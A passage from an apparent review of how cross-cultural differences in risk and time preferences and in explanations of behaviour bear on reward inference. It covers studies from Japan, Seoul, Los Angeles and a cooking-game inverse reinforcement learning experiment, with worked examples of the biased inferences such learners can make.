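These surveys rank countries, whereas a learner needs values for k or c. The risk questions in the Global Preference Survey involve only gains at even odds, which are a small part of what prospect theory, the best-known account of biased choice under risk, describes. *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China* summarises the theory's fourfold pattern: people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. A country's average answer about even odds therefore gives little guidance on how people there will treat lottery tickets or insurance. *All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) comes closer to what a learner needs. It measured the risk preferences of 2,939 people in 30 countries in detail and used structural equations to estimate the parameters of a model of choice.

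Discounting has a similar complication. Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, found that Chinese participants discounted future gains more than Americans did, but not future losses. A single "Chinese discount rate" would therefore be wrong for either gains or losses.

A country's measured patience also depends on how researchers ask. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) compared ten national measures of attitudes to time and found that one common factor explained about a third of the variation between countries. The Global Preference Survey's patience measure correlated at 0.63 with the share of people who chose to wait in another survey, but at −0.54 with a survey of how much people value an orientation towards the future. An engineer who set discount rates from people's stated values would get the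 order of many countries backwards.

Newer work suggests that the rankings are fairly solid but supports the same caution about method. Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, combined the existing datasets and found broadly similar patterns across them, with some systematic differences between methods. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of that research, reports that it covers 116 countries and that the rankings are remarkably stable among representative samples. But Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, conclude that people's self-descriptions and their behaviour in experiments capture distinct dimensions of a preference, so neither easily replaces the other.

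### Impatience or inflation

A person who expects prices to double within a year would be foolish to turn down $500 now for $550 later. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with very high inflation discounted future gains much more steeply than people elsewhere. A learner that attributed this to impatience would wrongly predict that they would not wait for a better meal or a longer holiday.

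Falk and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking respondents to assume that prices would stay the same, but it is hard to know how well people who have lived through a currency collapse can do this. Falling purchasing power also doesn't fully explain the extreme discounting. It should make people keen to postpone payments too, but in the countries with severe hyperinflation the extreme discounting appeared only for gains. General distrust of promises about the future might explain this better, since it gives people a reason to take money early but no reason to delay paying.

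Culture also seems to matter, since Wang and colleagues found that measures of national culture helped to explain discounting even after they controlled for economic conditions. Whatever the causes, national parameters are unlikely to stay fixed. Inflation can change within a few years, and *Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?* reports that preferences differ less between countries in more recent generations.

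### Pens and chocolates in Japan and the United States

Yamamoto, McDonald and Read (2025), in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, give an example of two countries that share a pattern but differ in a parameter. They studied the cross-modal effect, in which people mind waiting less when the earlier and later options are different kinds of thing. Some participants chose between getting a pen today or in 60 days, or between getting chocolates today or in 60 days. Others chose between a pen and chocolates, with one available today and the other in 60 days. By adding money to one option or the other, the researchers measured how much extra people needed to switch.

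| Participants | Premium on having it today, same good | Premium, different goods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 Americans | $5.53 | $3.67 | $1.86 |
| 701 Japanese (100 yen = $1) | $2.83 | $0.57 | $2.26 |

The Japanese participants were much more patient in both conditions, but the effect of mixing the goods was about the same size in each country. In a second experiment, where each person made all four kinds of choice, the effect was not significant among the Japanese participants alone, though two earlier trials in Japan had found it. The American and Japanese participants came from different online platforms, so part of the gap in patience could reflect who signs up for each. However, Japan also had the lowest discounting score of the 61 countries Ruggeri and colleagues studied.

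The experiment also offers a little evidence on how consistent people's choices are with each other, a separate question from how well ratings matched choices in Mumbai and California. Yamamoto and colleagues calculated the share of each person's choices that fitted a single discount rate. Only four Americans and three Japanese had a share below half, so the two groups look alike by this undemanding test. They differed slightly on a second check, in which 79 Americans (9 per cent) and 44 Japanese (6 per cent) turned down an extra $90, or 9,000 yen, when choosing between goods worth about $30. The researchers excluded these people as probably inattentive. A shopping site has no such check, so it would have to treat the same behaviour as noise or as a very strong preference.

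### One choice under two discount rates

Participants also answered 27 questions about money today or more money later, from which the researchers estimated k for each person. The average was 0.038 a day in the United States and 0.009 in Japan. Suppose somebody takes 100 now over 130 in a year. At the American rate, the later sum has a present value of

130 / (1 + 0.038 × 365) = 130 / 14.87 = 8.7

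and at the Japanese rate it is 130 / 4.285, or 30.3. Either rate predicts that the person will take the 100, so the choice tells a learner almost nothing about what the person wants.

The discount rate has more influence when the learner has to infer what the later option is worth to people. Suppose the 130 is the price of a bicycle that arrives in a year, and half the customers in a town choose the bicycle while half take 100 in cash. The noisy-rational formula then gives the two options equal value, whatever β is. The learner multiplies 100 by 1 + 365k to work out what the bicycle would be worth to these customers today.

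| Source of the discount rate | k per day | Inferred worth of the bicycle today |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0 | 100 |
| Japan, first experiment | 0.009 | 429 |
| Japan, second experiment | 0.012 | 538 |
| United States, second experiment | 0.025 | 1,013 |
| United States, first experiment | 0.038 | 1,487 |

With the rates from the first experiment, a learner calibrated in the United States would overestimate how much Japanese customers want the bicycle by a factor of 3.5. If it ignored discounting, it would underestimate this by a factor of 4.3, which is not much worse. With the rates from the second experiment, the learner would be off by a factor of 1.9 with the American calibration and 5.4 if it ignored discounting. How much a parameter from another country helps therefore depends heavily on which sample it came from, even when both samples come from the same platform.

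The average rates also don't represent typical people well. Yamamoto and colleagues asked participants whether they would take a month's income now or twice as much in a year. Someone with the average American k would value the later payment at 13 per cent of a month's income, and someone with the average Japanese k at 47 per cent, so both would refuse to wait. Yet 42 per cent of the American and 69 per cent of the Japanese participants chose to wait. If the formula holds, anyone who waits has a k below 1/365, or 0.0027.

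Part of the explanation is that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A few very impatient participants may also have pulled up the averages. At the break-even rate of 0.0027, the bicycle would be worth 200. The answers about income put the typical American somewhat above that rate and the typical Japanese participant below it. An engineer who used the average k would therefore badly overestimate how steeply people discount in Japan, and perhaps in the United States.

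### When a small error matters

The bicycle example has one unknown and one bias. Hong and colleagues studied more generally how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the human model is only slightly wrong. They measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual choice probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. They measured the reward's error as the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters.

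The pessimistic theorem applies when people can choose from a continuous range, such as any speed or any quantity. However small the error in the human model, and whatever the data, people could behave in a way that makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its maximum.

For example, suppose a learner sees somebody add exactly 7.31 grams of sugar to a cup of tea and infers a moderately sweet tooth. Suppose also that people who dislike sugar are a billion times more likely to add that exact amount than the learner's model predicts, but that hardly any of them ever do. Their overall behaviour is almost identical to what the model predicts, yet a person who does add 7.31 grams very probably dislikes sugar. Hong and colleagues give a numerical example with the same factor of a billion, and point out that the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. No known cultural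 difference looks like this. The theorem shows that a small modelling error does not by itself guarantee a small reward error, but it does not show that large errors are likely.

Their optimistic theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rising reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising the parameter further must not make that action attractive again. Somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. When the condition holds,

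average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c (unrelated to the loss-aversion constant) is larger when the probabilities of people's choices depend more sharply on the reward parameters. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it limits the squared error. To halve the guaranteed distance from the true reward, an engineer has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

Hong and colleagues apply this result to a wrong discount factor and show that the divergence is at most proportional to the gap between the true factor and the assumed one. This guarantee can be very weak. For a task with five possible moves and rewards no larger than 1, if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 per step and the true one is 0.95, the formula gives an upper limit of 800 on the divergence. A learner that predicted all five moves with equal probability would have a divergence of at most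 1.61. The theorem supports the view that better human models lead to better rewards, but an engineer cannot use it to determine whether American parameters are good enough for Japan.

The experiments are more encouraging. In simulated navigation tasks, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these players, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

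This test covers only models that lie between perfect play and one group's actual behaviour. An engineer who uses a human model from another country replaces one set of human biases with another, and the result could be less accurate than a model that assumes perfect rationality.

### When a bias helps

Biases can also make people's preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues describe two drivers about to merge into traffic. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, because that is best either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed, and stays in lane if they prefer to go slowly. An observer can therefore infer only the short-sighted driver's preference from their behaviour, provided the observer knows the driver is short-sighted.

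In simulations with small, randomly generated tasks, Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tried except loss aversion could, at some strength and with enough data, reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. These gains required the learner to have the correct model of the person. When it instead treated a biased person as noisy-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

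Chan and colleagues also found that learners assuming the right type of bias, but not its exact strength, still did better than learners assuming noisy rationality. This result matters most for the international evidence, because the surveys suggest that people in different countries share types of bias but differ in their strength. Engineers therefore have a reason to include hyperbolic discounting everywhere, even without a reliable local value of k. But the bicycle example suggests that the advantage can be small when the borrowed value is several times too high.

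### Learning the bias from data

An engineer could avoid borrowing parameters by learning people's biases from tasks with known rewards, as Shah and colleagues did with simulated people. The simulated people moved around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. The table shows the reward an assistant earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Simulated person | Learner assumes perfect choice | Learner assumes noisy-rational choice | Learner trains on tasks with known rewards |
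|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting, no noise | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Short-sighted, no noise | 83% | 77% | 81% |
| Noise only | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Hyperbolic discounting and noise | 53% | 77% | 99% |
| Short-sighted and noise | 78% | 91% | 96% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% |

A learner that assumed perfect choice still did well with a short-sighted person, because anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. The same learner failed almost completely when the person made random mistakes. In this task, leaving random mistakes out of the model could do far more damage than leaving out a bias. Leaving out a bias would probably do more harm in tasks where the strength of a preference matters, such as pricing the bicycle.

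The hyperbolic discounters in the table do not foresee that their preferences will change. Learning their bias from data helped most when their choices were also noisy. The neural network's inaccuracy lowered the reward. For a perfectly rational person, an exact model achieved 98 per cent of the maximum reward and the learned model about 87 per cent.

The learned model also needed a lot of data. Shah and colleagues trained it on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards before using it to infer rewards from another 1,000. A model trained on data from several countries without country labels would tend towards an average, and might fit neither Japan nor Argentina.

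## Explaining wrongdoing in Seoul and Los Angeles

Adding a discount rate or a term for loss aversion makes a human model more realistic, but the learner still attributes people's behavior mainly to what they want. Psychologists call this a dispositional explanation, one based on a person's traits and wants, as opposed to a situational explanation, which is based on circumstances, roles or norms. Studies in several countries suggest that people differ in how readily they use each kind.

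Reward inference tends, by design, to attribute behaviour to dispositions. Rawat and Rust quote Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation. A system can also apply the reward function in new settings, but only if people still want the same things there. The system accounts for some circumstances, such as which roads are open, because they limit people's options, but it leaves out norms and roles unless an engineer adds them.

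### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a dinner guest declines the last piece of food, and a learner starts with a 50 per cent chance that the guest likes it. If guests who like the food decline 10 per cent of the time and guests who dislike it decline 90 per cent of the time, then

P(likes it, given a refusal) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

Now suppose that taking the last piece is bad manners, so that 80 per cent of those who like the food decline it, along with 95 per cent of those who don't. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.475), or about 46 per cent, that someone who declines likes the food. This is close to the initial 50 per cent, so the learner has learned almost nothing from the refusal.

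If a learner applied the first pair of figures to guests who follow the norm, its estimates would become less accurate with each dinner. After three refusals, it would estimate about a 0.1 per cent chance that the guest likes the food, when the correct figure is 37 per cent.

### Six wrongs in two cities

Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, compared how people in Seoul and Los Angeles explain bad behaviour. In the summer of 2016 they recruited people on the streets of both cities, paid them about ten dollars each and read them six short stories. In each story, a man cheats a stranger at a market, beats his wife without provocation, hits a friend who hurt him by accident, steals a stranger's money, spreads a false rumour that someone is a thief, or starts a fight and bribes a witness to blame the other man. The final samples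 were 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles.

Participants first rated how bad each act was and what the man's community would think of him. They then heard the stories again and rated whether each act came from the kind of person he was (1) or from the situation (9), and how many people would have done the same in his place, from almost no one (1) to almost anyone (9).

| Average rating, from 1 to 9 | Seoul | Los Angeles |
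|---|---|---|
| Caused by the situation | 7.06 | 3.40 |
| Others would have done the same | 7.09 | 4.13 |
| The act itself (1 = extremely bad) | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| The man's reputation (1 = extremely bad) | 2.59 | 2.43 |

People in the two cities disagreed about the causes of all six acts, and most about the wife-beating (6.85 against 2.48 on the first question). But they judged the acts almost equally wrong and expected similar damage to the man's reputation. In both cities, people who blamed the situation more did not judge the acts significantly less wrong.

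A smaller difference appeared when the researchers changed the setting. Both groups judged acts less harshly when the acts happened far away, long ago or with the approval of community leaders. Distance in space and time softened the judgments more in Seoul, while the leaders' approval had a similar effect in both cities. Holbrook and colleagues hesitate to attribute the difference between the cities to situational thinking, because earlier research found the same pattern in a Ukrainian town, and they know of no evidence that people there favour situational explanations.

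The direction of the difference in explanations is more believable than its size, which is suspiciously large. The averages on the first question are more than three standard deviations apart, which is rare in psychology. The Seoul averages for six very different acts all fall between 6.85 and 7.24, so participants there may have applied a general belief about behaviour, or habitually used one part of the scale, instead of weighing each case. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance, and people who stop for an interviewer in a big city may not represent their country.

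### Murders, fish and acquaintances

Earlier studies used different methods and found a difference in the same direction. In Joan Miller's 1984 study, Americans and Indians of several ages explained the behavior of people they knew. American adults referred more to traits and Indian adults more to context. Young children in the two countries differed much less, which suggests that people learn these habits as they grow up.

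In 1994, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared newspaper reports of similar murders. According to Holbrook and colleagues, reporters at the Chinese-language *World Journal* wrote more about circumstances, such as the murderer's isolation, a bad relationship with the victim or the availability of guns. Reporters at *The New York Times* wrote more about the murderer's character. Morris and Peng found a similar contrast when they asked Chinese and American participants to explain murders. They also developed a test in which participants see one fish swimming ahead of a group and say why. An internal explanation is that the fish is leading the others, and an external one is that the others are chasing it.

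In a 1999 review of this research, Incheol Choi, Richard Nisbett and Ara Norenzayan concluded that people in East Asia also explain behaviour by dispositions, but give more weight to the situation, especially when it is easy to see. Magid, Sarkol and Mesoudi (2017), in *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity*, add that people of higher social status give more dispositional explanations in both Western and non-Western countries. Some of the gap between two samples could therefore reflect differences in social status.

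The Seoul results do not fit the review's conclusion well. Holbrook and colleagues wrote their stories with few mitigating circumstances, so the situation was hard to see, and the gap between the cities should have been small if the review is right. Either the direct question about causes prompted people in Seoul to think of circumstances the stories left out, or situational explanation depends less on visible cues than the review proposed.

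### An essay written to order

The most serious contrary evidence concerns correspondence bias, the tendency to infer that someone's attitudes match their behaviour even when the situation explains it. In the standard test, participants read a student's essay for or against the death penalty, learn that a teacher assigned the position, and guess what the student thinks. If every student writes what the teacher assigns, the side an essay takes is not evidence of the writer's opinion. A reward learner unaware of the assignment would make the same mistake as a reader who ignored it.

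Douglas Krull and colleagues reported in 1999 that correspondence bias appeared in both collectivist and individualist cultures. In 2002, Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama found a stronger bias in 58 American students than in 49 Japanese students. The students rated writers' attitudes on a scale from 1 (against the death penalty) to 15 (in favour). The Americans placed writers who argued for and against it 7.5 points apart, and the Japanese placed them 2.3 points apart. These gaps were equivalent to 2.47 and 0.74 standard deviations, though the Japanese estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 1.59.

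Klein and colleagues also repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2*. Their 7,197 participants placed the writers 6.5 points apart, an effect of 1.82 standard deviations. The effect was 1.81 in the more WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the less WEIRD ones, and it was statistically significant in every sample. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias* lists this as a successful replication, but the success applies to the bias, not to the difference between Americans and Japanese.

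Klein and colleagues avoided drawing conclusions about that difference from the pooled figures. *The Atlantic*'s article *Psychology's Replication Crisis Is Running Out of Excuses* reports Miyamoto's objection that the less WEIRD group combined cultures as different as Mexico, Japan and South Africa. The objection is fair, since the 2002 claim was about Japan. An informal, unsigned reanalysis, *Data Prepping*, found that the size of the bias differed between 794 Americans and 38 Japanese participants (p = 0.04), and also between Americans and Chinese. The reanalysis cannot confirm the original finding because it does not state which country showed the larger bias, but it illustrates how an average over many countries could hide differences between particular ones.

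Part of the bias may also be reasonable. Klein and colleagues found that participants inferred a stronger attitude from essays they considered more persuasive, and a student who argues a position well may be more likely to believe it. People in every sample inferred attitudes from assigned behaviour, so dispositional inference is not peculiar to the West.

### Divisions within East Asia

Recent work also casts doubt on whether "East" and "West" are the right units of comparison. *Self-Enhancement Mentality or Cognitive Preferences?* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with participants from the United States, mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan. Explanations differed among the East Asian samples, and those from some samples, including mainland China and Singapore, resembled the American explanations.

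The results also depended on the question format. Participants' ratings of causes on a scale supported the theory that cultures differ in how people think about causes, but their rankings of the causes were more consistent with a rival theory that people explain events in ways that flatter themselves, more strongly in some cultures than in others. Holbrook and colleagues used only rating scales, so it is unclear whether rankings would have shown the same gap between Seoul and Los Angeles.

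Other researchers tried to show that culture itself causes the difference, not income, schooling or politics. In a 1997 experiment, students in Hong Kong looked at American icons such as Mickey Mouse, Chinese icons such as the Great Wall, or neutral pictures, and then explained why the front fish was swimming ahead of the others. Those who had seen the American icons were more confident that it was leading them. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*, consistently failed to reproduce this result in six preregistered experiments with about 2,700 people in total.

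They point out that Hong Kong has changed a lot since 1997, so people there may no longer switch between two cultural outlooks. The original finding may also have been a fluke. Either way, the failures weaken the evidence that culture causes these differences, though they do not test whether the countries differ.

### From cause to blame

Several studies have found that people in East Asia blame and punish wrongdoers as much as people elsewhere do, or more. This is surprising if they also attribute more wrongdoing to circumstances, which might be expected to make them more lenient. Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025), in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, propose that groups differ in how much their explanation of an act affects their verdict.

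In one of their studies, 91 European American and 76 East Asian American students read about immoral acts, such as stealing a cousin's credit card. They rated how much blame each person deserved, then rated on a seven-point scale whether the person or the situation had caused the act. Each one-point step towards "the person" was associated with 0.38 more points of blame among the European Americans but only 0.23 among the East Asian Americans. In two further studies, participants chose punishments for crimes, from none to life in prison without parole. The link between explanation and punishment was again weaker among the Asian American participants.

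The Los Angeles and Seoul data show weak signs of the same pattern. In Los Angeles, people who blamed the situation more tended to judge the acts slightly less wrong (a correlation of 0.23, just short of statistical significance), while people in Seoul showed no such tendency (−0.10). The samples are too small to establish a difference between the cities, and judging an act wrong is not the same as blaming the person who did it.

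Park and colleagues did their research in the United States, mostly with students, so the results may not hold in Seoul or Beijing. The two groups' explanations differed only in limited cases, which is further evidence that situational explanation is not a fixed trait of people with Asian backgrounds. Participants also gave their verdicts before their explanations. If European Americans feel more need to justify a verdict they have already given, their verdicts and explanations would be more closely linked even if explanations had no more influence on their judgment than on the other group's.

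### Observers and actors

All of these studies measure how observers explain acts, not how actors decide what to do. The participants in Seoul explained a theft by an imaginary man, and their explanations are no evidence of why anyone in Seoul steals. To justify lowering β for Korean users, or giving norms more weight in a model of their choices, an engineer would need other evidence, such as the experiments in which Savani and colleagues watched people choose. Likewise, an engineer could learn the 80 and 95 per cent figures in the dinner example only by observing guests.

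Observers may be right about the people around them. If norms constrain behaviour more tightly in one city than in the other, situational explanations will be more accurate there, but the ratings cannot show whether norms differ in this way.

The research bears more directly on annotators, because an annotator is an observer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a colleague lied to their manager. One candidate answer is a warning that the colleague is dishonest, and another is a question about what pressure the colleague was under. Annotators in Los Angeles might favour the first and annotators in Seoul the second, even if they agreed that the lie was wrong. If so, a developer who checked only whether annotators agreed about right and wrong would miss the disagreement. This is a prediction, because none of these studies tested chatbot answers.

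This evidence bears indirectly on reward inference. It suggests that some groups tend more strongly than others to explain an act mainly by what the person wanted. Engineers who build this tendency into a learner have made a design choice that people elsewhere might not have made, but the evidence does not show whose choices the learner will misread.

### Inferring what the person knew

A learner can rely less on dispositional explanation if it infers more than the reward. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows about the lane might conclude that they want to be hit. A better explanation is that the pedestrian has not noticed the lane.

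Rane and colleagues therefore infer the reward together with the person's construal, the simplified picture of the task that the person uses to plan. Writing R for the reward and C for the construal,

P(R, C, given the path) is proportional to P(the path, given R and C) × P(R, C)

The standard method uses only one construal, the true layout of the world, while the joint method tests several to find which combination of wants and understanding best explains the path.

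Their test used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal, separated by square blocks. Some blocks had light-blue notches that a person could walk through. The researchers simulated four people and recorded each one's path through three mazes. Two preferred pink and two preferred yellow, and in each pair only one realised that the notches were passable. The hardest case was the person who preferred pink but did not understand the notches. This person could see a way to the pink goal in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. The reward-only learner concluded with high confidence that the person preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the person understood the notches, the two learners did about equally well.

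One hundred participants then watched the same paths and said whether each person understood the notches and which goal that person preferred. Seventy per cent identified the preference correctly in the hardest case, and 98 or 99 per cent did so in the other three. Their preference judgments correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and at 0.757 with the reward-only learner's.

Each correlation rests on only four cases, so it is less impressive than it looks. Participants also read in the instructions that some people might not notice the notches, and that everyone would head for their favourite colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can reason about someone else's understanding when told that it may be incomplete, but not that they would think of this possibility themselves. Rane and colleagues did not compare countries, so it is unknown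 whether the human judgments would vary between them as the attribution research might suggest.

A norm differs from a construal, since the polite guest understands that the food is available, but an engineer can likewise treat it as a second unknown. Suppose the learner has to infer whether the norm against taking the last piece applies. It observes the guest decline the food in company and later take the same food when alone, where the norm doesn't apply and the original 10 and 90 per cent hold.

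| Initial chance that the norm applies | Chance that the guest likes the food, after the refusal | After the guest also takes it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 16% | 63% |
| 50% | 33% | 81% |
| 90% | 44% | 87% |

The second observation helps because it shows the person choosing without the obstacle, as did the maze in which the pink goal was within reach. The initial chance also matters, and a sensible value for one city may be a poor one for another. Rane and colleagues could list every construal in advance because they had designed the mazes. But an engineer who has never encountered the norm would leave it off the list, and the learner would then use the first row of the table.

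## Learning altruism from two groups in a cooking game

An engineer could have a learner infer a separate reward function for each community instead of guessing its norms. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this at the University of Washington with a soup-making video game. One ethnic group shared more than the other, and inverse reinforcement learning produced a reward function for that group with a higher value on sharing. Whether the learner had learned each group's values depends on its human model, which was the same for both groups.

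### Two unequal kitchens

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks in neighbouring kitchens each try to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns its cook 10 points. The left-hand cook has onions close to the stove, while the right-hand cook has to walk much farther for them. Either can leave an onion for the other on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but the left-hand cook loses time by helping and gains no points.

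Participants played on the left in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in Round 2. They did not know that the other cook was a bot. In Rounds 1 and 3, the bot asked for help by displaying an exclamation mark on the bridge whenever it passed there empty-handed. In Round 2, a random half of the participants played with a bot that left onions for them, and the other half played with one that never did.

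The researchers recruited 300 US residents online, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected more sharing from the Latino participants because earlier work describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist. In Round 1 the Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and the White participants shared 0.14. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, reports a gap of 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If sharing followed a bell curve, a random Latino participant would share more than a random White participant about 61 per cent of the time. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation.

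The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in Round 1. It could not be tested in Round 2, because participants then had the worse kitchen and the researchers counted the onions they received. In Round 3, where it could be tested, it was not significant. But participants who had received help in Round 2 roughly doubled their sharing in Round 3, while the others hardly changed theirs. One minute with a helpful bot therefore changed sharing by about as much as the groups differed.

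### From movements to a reward function

The researchers cut the Round 1 recordings into traces, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. They removed the moments when the participant stood still. In 476 of the 2,958 traces, the participant shared the onion by putting it on the bridge. The researchers trained one reward function on the Latino traces and one on the White traces. They also trained two benchmarks, one on all the sharing traces and one on all the others.

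They described each moment of play with 18 hand-chosen numbers. Ten give the cook's direction and position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove. Four mark progress along the shortest path to the stove with an onion. The last four record whether there are onions on the bridge or in the pot, and whether each cook is holding one.

A small neural network converts these numbers into a reward. The training method, maximum-entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning, keeps the noisy-rational human model and works in a loop:

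1. Start with an arbitrary reward function.
2. Train a simulated cook to earn as much of that reward as possible.
3. Compare how often the simulated cook and the participants visit each state of the game.
4. Raise the reward of states the participants visit more often, lower the reward of those they visit less often, and return to step 2.

Suppose participants spend 6 per cent of their time in states with an onion on the bridge and the simulated cook spends 2 per cent. The difference is positive, so the reward for those states rises. The rewards stop changing once the simulated cook visits each state as often as the participants do.

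To compare the results, the researchers rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1, then calculated a sharing ratio by dividing the average reward along a sharing route by the average reward along a cooking route. The non-sharing benchmark had the lowest ratio, followed in increasing order by the White, Latino and fully altruistic reward functions.

The trace counts are hard to reconcile with the sharing averages. The 2,482 onions that went into participants' own pots could have made at most 827 soups, which implies about 0.58 shared onions per soup, far above either group's average. Averaging each person's ratio separately may explain some of the gap. The 476 shared onions are 16 per cent of all the onions carried, so the published averages may be the proportion of onions shared rather than the number shared per soup. The same group would have shared more on either measure.

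### New kitchens and a donation game

The researchers then applied the reward functions to six new layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two and about the same number in one. The Latino reward function had the higher sharing ratio in all six. But no people played these layouts, so it is unknown whether the two groups would have differed there.

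The preprint ends here. The journal version has the same sample, Round 1 averages and traces, and adds a "Keep or Donate" game. An agent starts with 5 units of money and its poorer partner with 2. Both have unpredictable expenses, and the agent receives a larger salary. At each step the agent keeps its money or donates one unit.

The researchers transferred two reward values from the cooking game by hand. They treated "onions in pot" as "I have the resource" and gave it a value of 1 for every agent. They treated "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource" and gave it a value of 0.08 for the White-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent. The Latino-trained agent donated more often.

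This is unsurprising, since its reward function placed more than three times as much value on the partner having money. The values also differ more than the behaviour did, since the Latino participants had shared only 1.7 times as much as the White participants. The other cook holding an onion is not a clear sign of help, because the bot also fetched its own onions.

Oliveira and colleagues did not run the donation game with people. They accept that if people behaved differently from the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned. They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when it was framed in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, which suggests that generosity in one setting may not predict generosity in another well.

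### Picking up values by watching

The argument for culturally attuned machines is that communities differ in what they consider acceptable, so a fixed set of values, or one learned from the whole internet, will suit some better than others. Children learn local values largely by watching the people around them. In a statement from the University of Washington (2025), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, describes such values as more "caught" than "taught". The team drew on earlier research in which 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more inclined to altruism than other children. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture before deploying it there.

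A reward function, unlike a copy of people's behaviour, can guide a system in new situations, and an engineer can inspect it, for example by checking the value it assigns to the other cook having an onion.

The preprint described the work as the first demonstration that machines could potentially learn values "continually" from people. The journal version more modestly calls it a proof of concept for learning "culturally-typical behaviors and values". That claim is easier to defend because each agent learned only once, from about a minute of play per person.

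A machine that learns by watching people may also learn their prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and propose filters on what the system learns and does. Choosing those filters requires standards that do not come from the observed behaviour, so somebody would still have to decide on some values in advance. The comparison with children is also too favourable to the machine, because a child sees the same people in many situations and can ask them why they acted as they did.

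### One human model for both groups

The learner assumed that all players were equally consistent, understood the game, and noticed everything in the 18 features. It therefore attributed every difference in behaviour to a difference in reward. But behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they act on it, so other explanations fit the Round 1 averages just as well.

In the table, each onion is a separate noisy-rational choice between cooking and sharing. With three onions to a soup, the White participants cooked 3 onions for every 0.14 they shared. If β is 1, the reward gap in favour of cooking is ln(3/0.14) = 3.06. Each row reproduces both averages by changing only one thing.

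| What differs | White participants | Latino participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap in favour of cooking (β = 1 for both) | 3.06 | 2.53 |
| Consistency, β (reward gap = 3.06 for both) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Share of chances to help that participants notice | 60% | 100% |

The second row works because sharing is the rarer action, so a group that makes slightly more random errors will share more. Nothing in the study suggests that the Latino participants were careless, but the learner could not have detected carelessness if there had been any.

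Participants may also have understood the game differently. The tutorial checked that they could move, carry ingredients and deliver a soup, but some may still have thought that answering the call for help was part of the task. Skill also affects the measure, making slower players look more generous. Someone who shares one onion and delivers two soups scores 0.5, while someone who shares one onion and delivers four soups scores 0.25.

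The researchers did not measure what participants believed about the other cook, and some may have guessed that it was a bot. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but that people in Japan did not. If more people in one of the cooking-game groups suspected a bot, that group might have shared less without caring less about people. Participants may also have differed in whether they expected a favour in return. *Homo cooperans* (2026), an experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries, found that beliefs about cooperation, social norms and preferences all influenced whether people cooperated, to degrees that varied by country.

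The low stakes make the reward ambiguous. Participants earned a flat fee, about two dollars for ten minutes on the main recruitment site, and nothing extra for soups. Somebody who did not care about points could share without giving up anything they valued. Their sharing ratio would then be high, as it would for somebody who cared a great deal about the other cook.

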